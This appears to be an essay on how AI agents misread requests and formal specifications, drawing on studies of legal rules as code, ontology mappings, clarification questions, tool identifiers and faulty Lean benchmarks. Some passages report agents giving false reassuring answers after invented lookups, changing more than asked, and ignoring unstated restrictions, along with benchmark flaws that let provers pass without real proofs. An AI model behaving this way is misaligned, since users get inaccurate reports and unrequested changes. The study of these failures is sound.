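The organiser can also test the result without knowing how the system interpreted her request. Before the forms go out, she can check how many papers are on the list, whether it includes one she knows the reviewers rejected, and whether it includes the one that won its appeal. A list of all 200 papers would fail the first two checks. These checks, which software developers call acceptance tests, would take her a few minutes.

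The answers should come from a source other than the interpretation being tested, as attempts to turn policy into code show. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes experiments with ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid in seven American states. According to the Digital Government Hub, which hosts the report, the models converted policy into code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy's logic was simple. It recommends that people review the output.

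In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had four newer models write programs that decide whether a South Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. He compared their decisions with a rule he wrote himself and with what companies stated in 10,901 annual reports.

| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Agreement with Bae's own rule | Agreement with the companies |
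|---|---|---|
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| The provisions that Bae's software selected | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The first column alone suggests that the programs were almost perfect and that supplying the law helped twice as much as the second column indicates. Part of the difference is unavoidable because Bae's rule agrees with the companies only 89.1% of the time, and a program that copies the rule copies its mistakes. The companies can also be wrong about their own status. The records needed checking too, like the reference queries in the SQL benchmarks. About 2% of the labels that Bae's software extracted from the reports were wrong, and correcting them changed one of his conclusions.

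Questions about cases near a boundary are the most informative. Bae's rule matched the reports only 77% of the time for companies whose revenue was within 20% of the legal limit.

Comparing several translations is one way to find such cases. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules. A program then listed every combination of facts on which two versions disagreed, and a language model turned some of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge. About half of the pairs of versions with enough concepts in common disagreed on at least one case. One story, about a gym that limited its liability for injuries, exposed an error by Kimi K2.5, which had required two conditions where either was enough. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

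### Mappings that record their relation

A mapping can carry some of this information. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2021) describes a table format with one correspondence per row. It recommends a fixed set of relations, including "equivalent class" and "subclass of", and the format has fields for how someone established the match and which version of which tool they used. *OxO2* (2025), which describes a browser for such mappings, also lists a field for the person responsible.

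In this format, the row for the conference would have AcceptedPaper as the subject, "subclass of" as the relation and Paper as the object. Mailing software that read the relation could avoid substituting Paper for AcceptedPaper, or the reverse. If someone later found a fault in the matching tool, the version field would show which other rows to check.

The format records a relation but doesn't verify it. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (Conde-Herreros, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 and three other models write SSSOM mappings, with justifications, for OAEI's conference ontologies. The models proposed good candidates, especially where names were similar, but struggled to choose the relation and to separate terms with different meanings. A model can therefore write a fluent justification for the wrong relation. Adding the fields takes little work, but somebody who knows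 both vocabularies has to check the rows that important requests depend on.

### Permission to stop and ask

Telling a system to ask questions is useful only if it notices when it needs to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 48 computer tasks and gave the tasks to 20 agents, each combining a model with the software that runs it. They did not answer the agents' questions, but used the agents' results on the complete instructions to estimate what answers would have achieved.

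| Information given | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

An agent that lacks the goal often can't continue, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent that lacks only the restrictions can finish the job and seldom asks about them. The zero is harsh because the test judged agents by rules that nobody had told them, but it shows how much harm omitting a restriction can do. The conference mailing resembles the last row because the system finished it without difficulty.

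Agents don't always ask for clarification when they can. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on incomplete office tasks with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average about halfway through the work, when an agent might already have sent the forms. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to help. It proposes training models with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question.

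In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm that can follow when agents don't ask for clarification. They gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks in wordings that ranged from explicit to vague. The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they should have, in 56 to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target changes. Agents were hardly more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared live system.

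Asking too many questions is also a problem. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which suggests that approval can become a habit. The organiser's instruction avoids some of this by specifying what should prompt a question and requiring the question before anything goes out.

### Tools that accept only shared identifiers

Some mistakes can be prevented without relying on the model's judgement. In an example from *The Semantic Training Gap*, a user asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search returned nothing, so the agent reported that quality was excellent, even though the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

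The paper tests whether listing the permitted identifiers in a tool prevents errors, using 72 routine questions about simulated data from six industries. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, Qwen3-32B invented an identifier in 31 cases (43%) and gave a correct result in only 14. When the tools listed the permitted values, it invented none and all 72 results were correct. The cause of the other 27 failures, which were empty results, is unclear because the results table counts them separately from the invented identifiers, while the text attributes them to those identifiers.

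The comparison also gives the remedy an unfair advantage, because with free text the model had no list showing that the bonding station was S4. The system attached more information to each identifier, such as the defects possible at that station, but the paper concedes that a plain list would probably have removed most of the invented values. Writing the configuration for one industry took four to eight hours, plus one to three days of research, and the largest configuration covered only 14 stations.

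The paper's evidence of drift between agents is weaker still. It comes from a separate platform and consists of observations without counts. The agents there used different names, different versions of the station list, and different tools. One access point offered four tools and another offered none, so two agents could answer the same question differently. The proposed rule is that all agents in a session must use the same tools and the same version of the list.

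A valid identifier can still have the wrong meaning. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, required a model to look up OMOP codes instead of recalling them. On 48 drug names, the number of valid answers rose from none to 48. In a wider test of 150 medical terms, the model and human experts both found a code for 142. On those 142, 8.5% of the model's choices were still completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the experts'. A restricted list would not have stopped the organiser's mailing either, because "Paper" is a valid identifier.

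### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Formal mathematics is a good test of how much precision can achieve. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but the kernel can't check whether that statement is the one the mathematician intended.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. They divide the faults into three groups:

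| Where the fault lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | A missing condition; half of a two-part question left out; a rule for positive whole numbers that also covers zero |
| Checking and scoring | An axiom that lets a prover assume what it should prove; a software bug that reports success without a checked proof |
| Source and upkeep | An error in the original problem; a definition that changes between versions |

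Some translation faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula can therefore look the same as the textbook's but mean something different.

Automatic checks of about 10,000 problems produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding numbers that made a supposed theorem false. Many of the problems appear in several versions of the same collection, and half of the 398 were unsound axioms in a single collection, so these totals aren't error rates.

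Faults in a problem statement can lower or raise an AI system's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak can raise the score instead. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Aristotle's proof was correct, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until its proof showed how easy the weaker version was.

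Language models can help find such faults, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its reports were right. Both models in the test were better at detecting a missing condition than at checking whether the Lean code expressed the intended goal. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

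### What better models can infer

More capable models may make some of this advice unnecessary. A human assistant would not send registration forms to rejected authors, and a strong model could probably infer from the form's purpose that it shouldn't either. Better models should also make fewer mistakes like Kimi's, where the answer was in the legal text and official guidance.

Models that do well with complete instructions can still do poorly when information is missing or ambiguous. In AM-Bench, the two GPT models had the highest success rates of the five models when they had all the information, but ranked fourth and fifth when some was missing or ambiguous. Part of that drop may be due to the scoring, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and no credit for asking.

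Inference also needs evidence. One Korean provision let companies keep their old status for a time after the rules changed. For companies covered by the provision in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that matched the annual reports 93.5% of the time when it had the provision, but only 34.8% of the time when it received a fixed selection of the law that left the provision out. A better search or a question to someone who knew the law could supply the missing provision.

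In other cases, nobody has settled the answer. The same Korean provision expired on 31 March 2018. At the time, companies that outgrew the limits normally kept small-company status for three more years, but one sentence excluded companies covered by the provision. It is unclear whether that exclusion ended with the provision or was permanent. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation. Where the two readings lead to different results, 130 company reports fit the permanent exclusion and 59 fit the temporary one. A model could describe both readings and predict what most companies would do, but without a ruling it could not determine which reading is correct.

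*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. Eight models split four to four on whether the Act prohibits a system, sold to police, that categorises people by race from their faces. They disagreed about whether an exception covers all such use by police or only use on data that police acquired lawfully, and legal commentators disagree about this too. *Know Your Limits* (2026) proposes that software find the smallest changes that would resolve a conflict in the formal version of a law and let a lawyer choose among them.

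The organiser's request could have a gap of this kind if she has never decided whether "accepted" includes papers that the reviewers accepted on condition of major changes. The theory of natural latents doesn't help, because it concerns concepts that the evidence already determines. A better model might detect the gap sooner and produce a clearer question, but she would still have to decide whether to include those papers.

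### Why exhaustive specification is not the cure

If the organiser tries to remove every ambiguity in advance, each sentence she adds will contain more terms that need translating. Her definition depends on the word "decision", which the other database might use for a single reviewer's recommendation. A longer text also has more details that can change in translation, like the time limit in Ahir's example that changed from milliseconds to microseconds.

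Extra detail can create a new ambiguity. Deciding whether a Korean company was a small enterprise already requires at least five provisions from four layers of law. The drafters of the 2014 transitional provision added a sentence about the three-year extension, and that sentence can be read in two ways. A similar provision from 2009 had no such sentence. A finished statement in Lean is unambiguous, but a person or a model still has to choose the right one.

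Adding detail selectively is more practical. The organiser can have two or three systems translate a short request, compare the lists they produce, and add a rule only for the papers on which they differ. This takes a few extra runs and misses any error that all the systems make. For unforeseen cases, she can give a default that suits the task, such as leaving out any paper whose status is unclear and listing it separately. If one of those papers turns out to be accepted, its authors get their form a day late.
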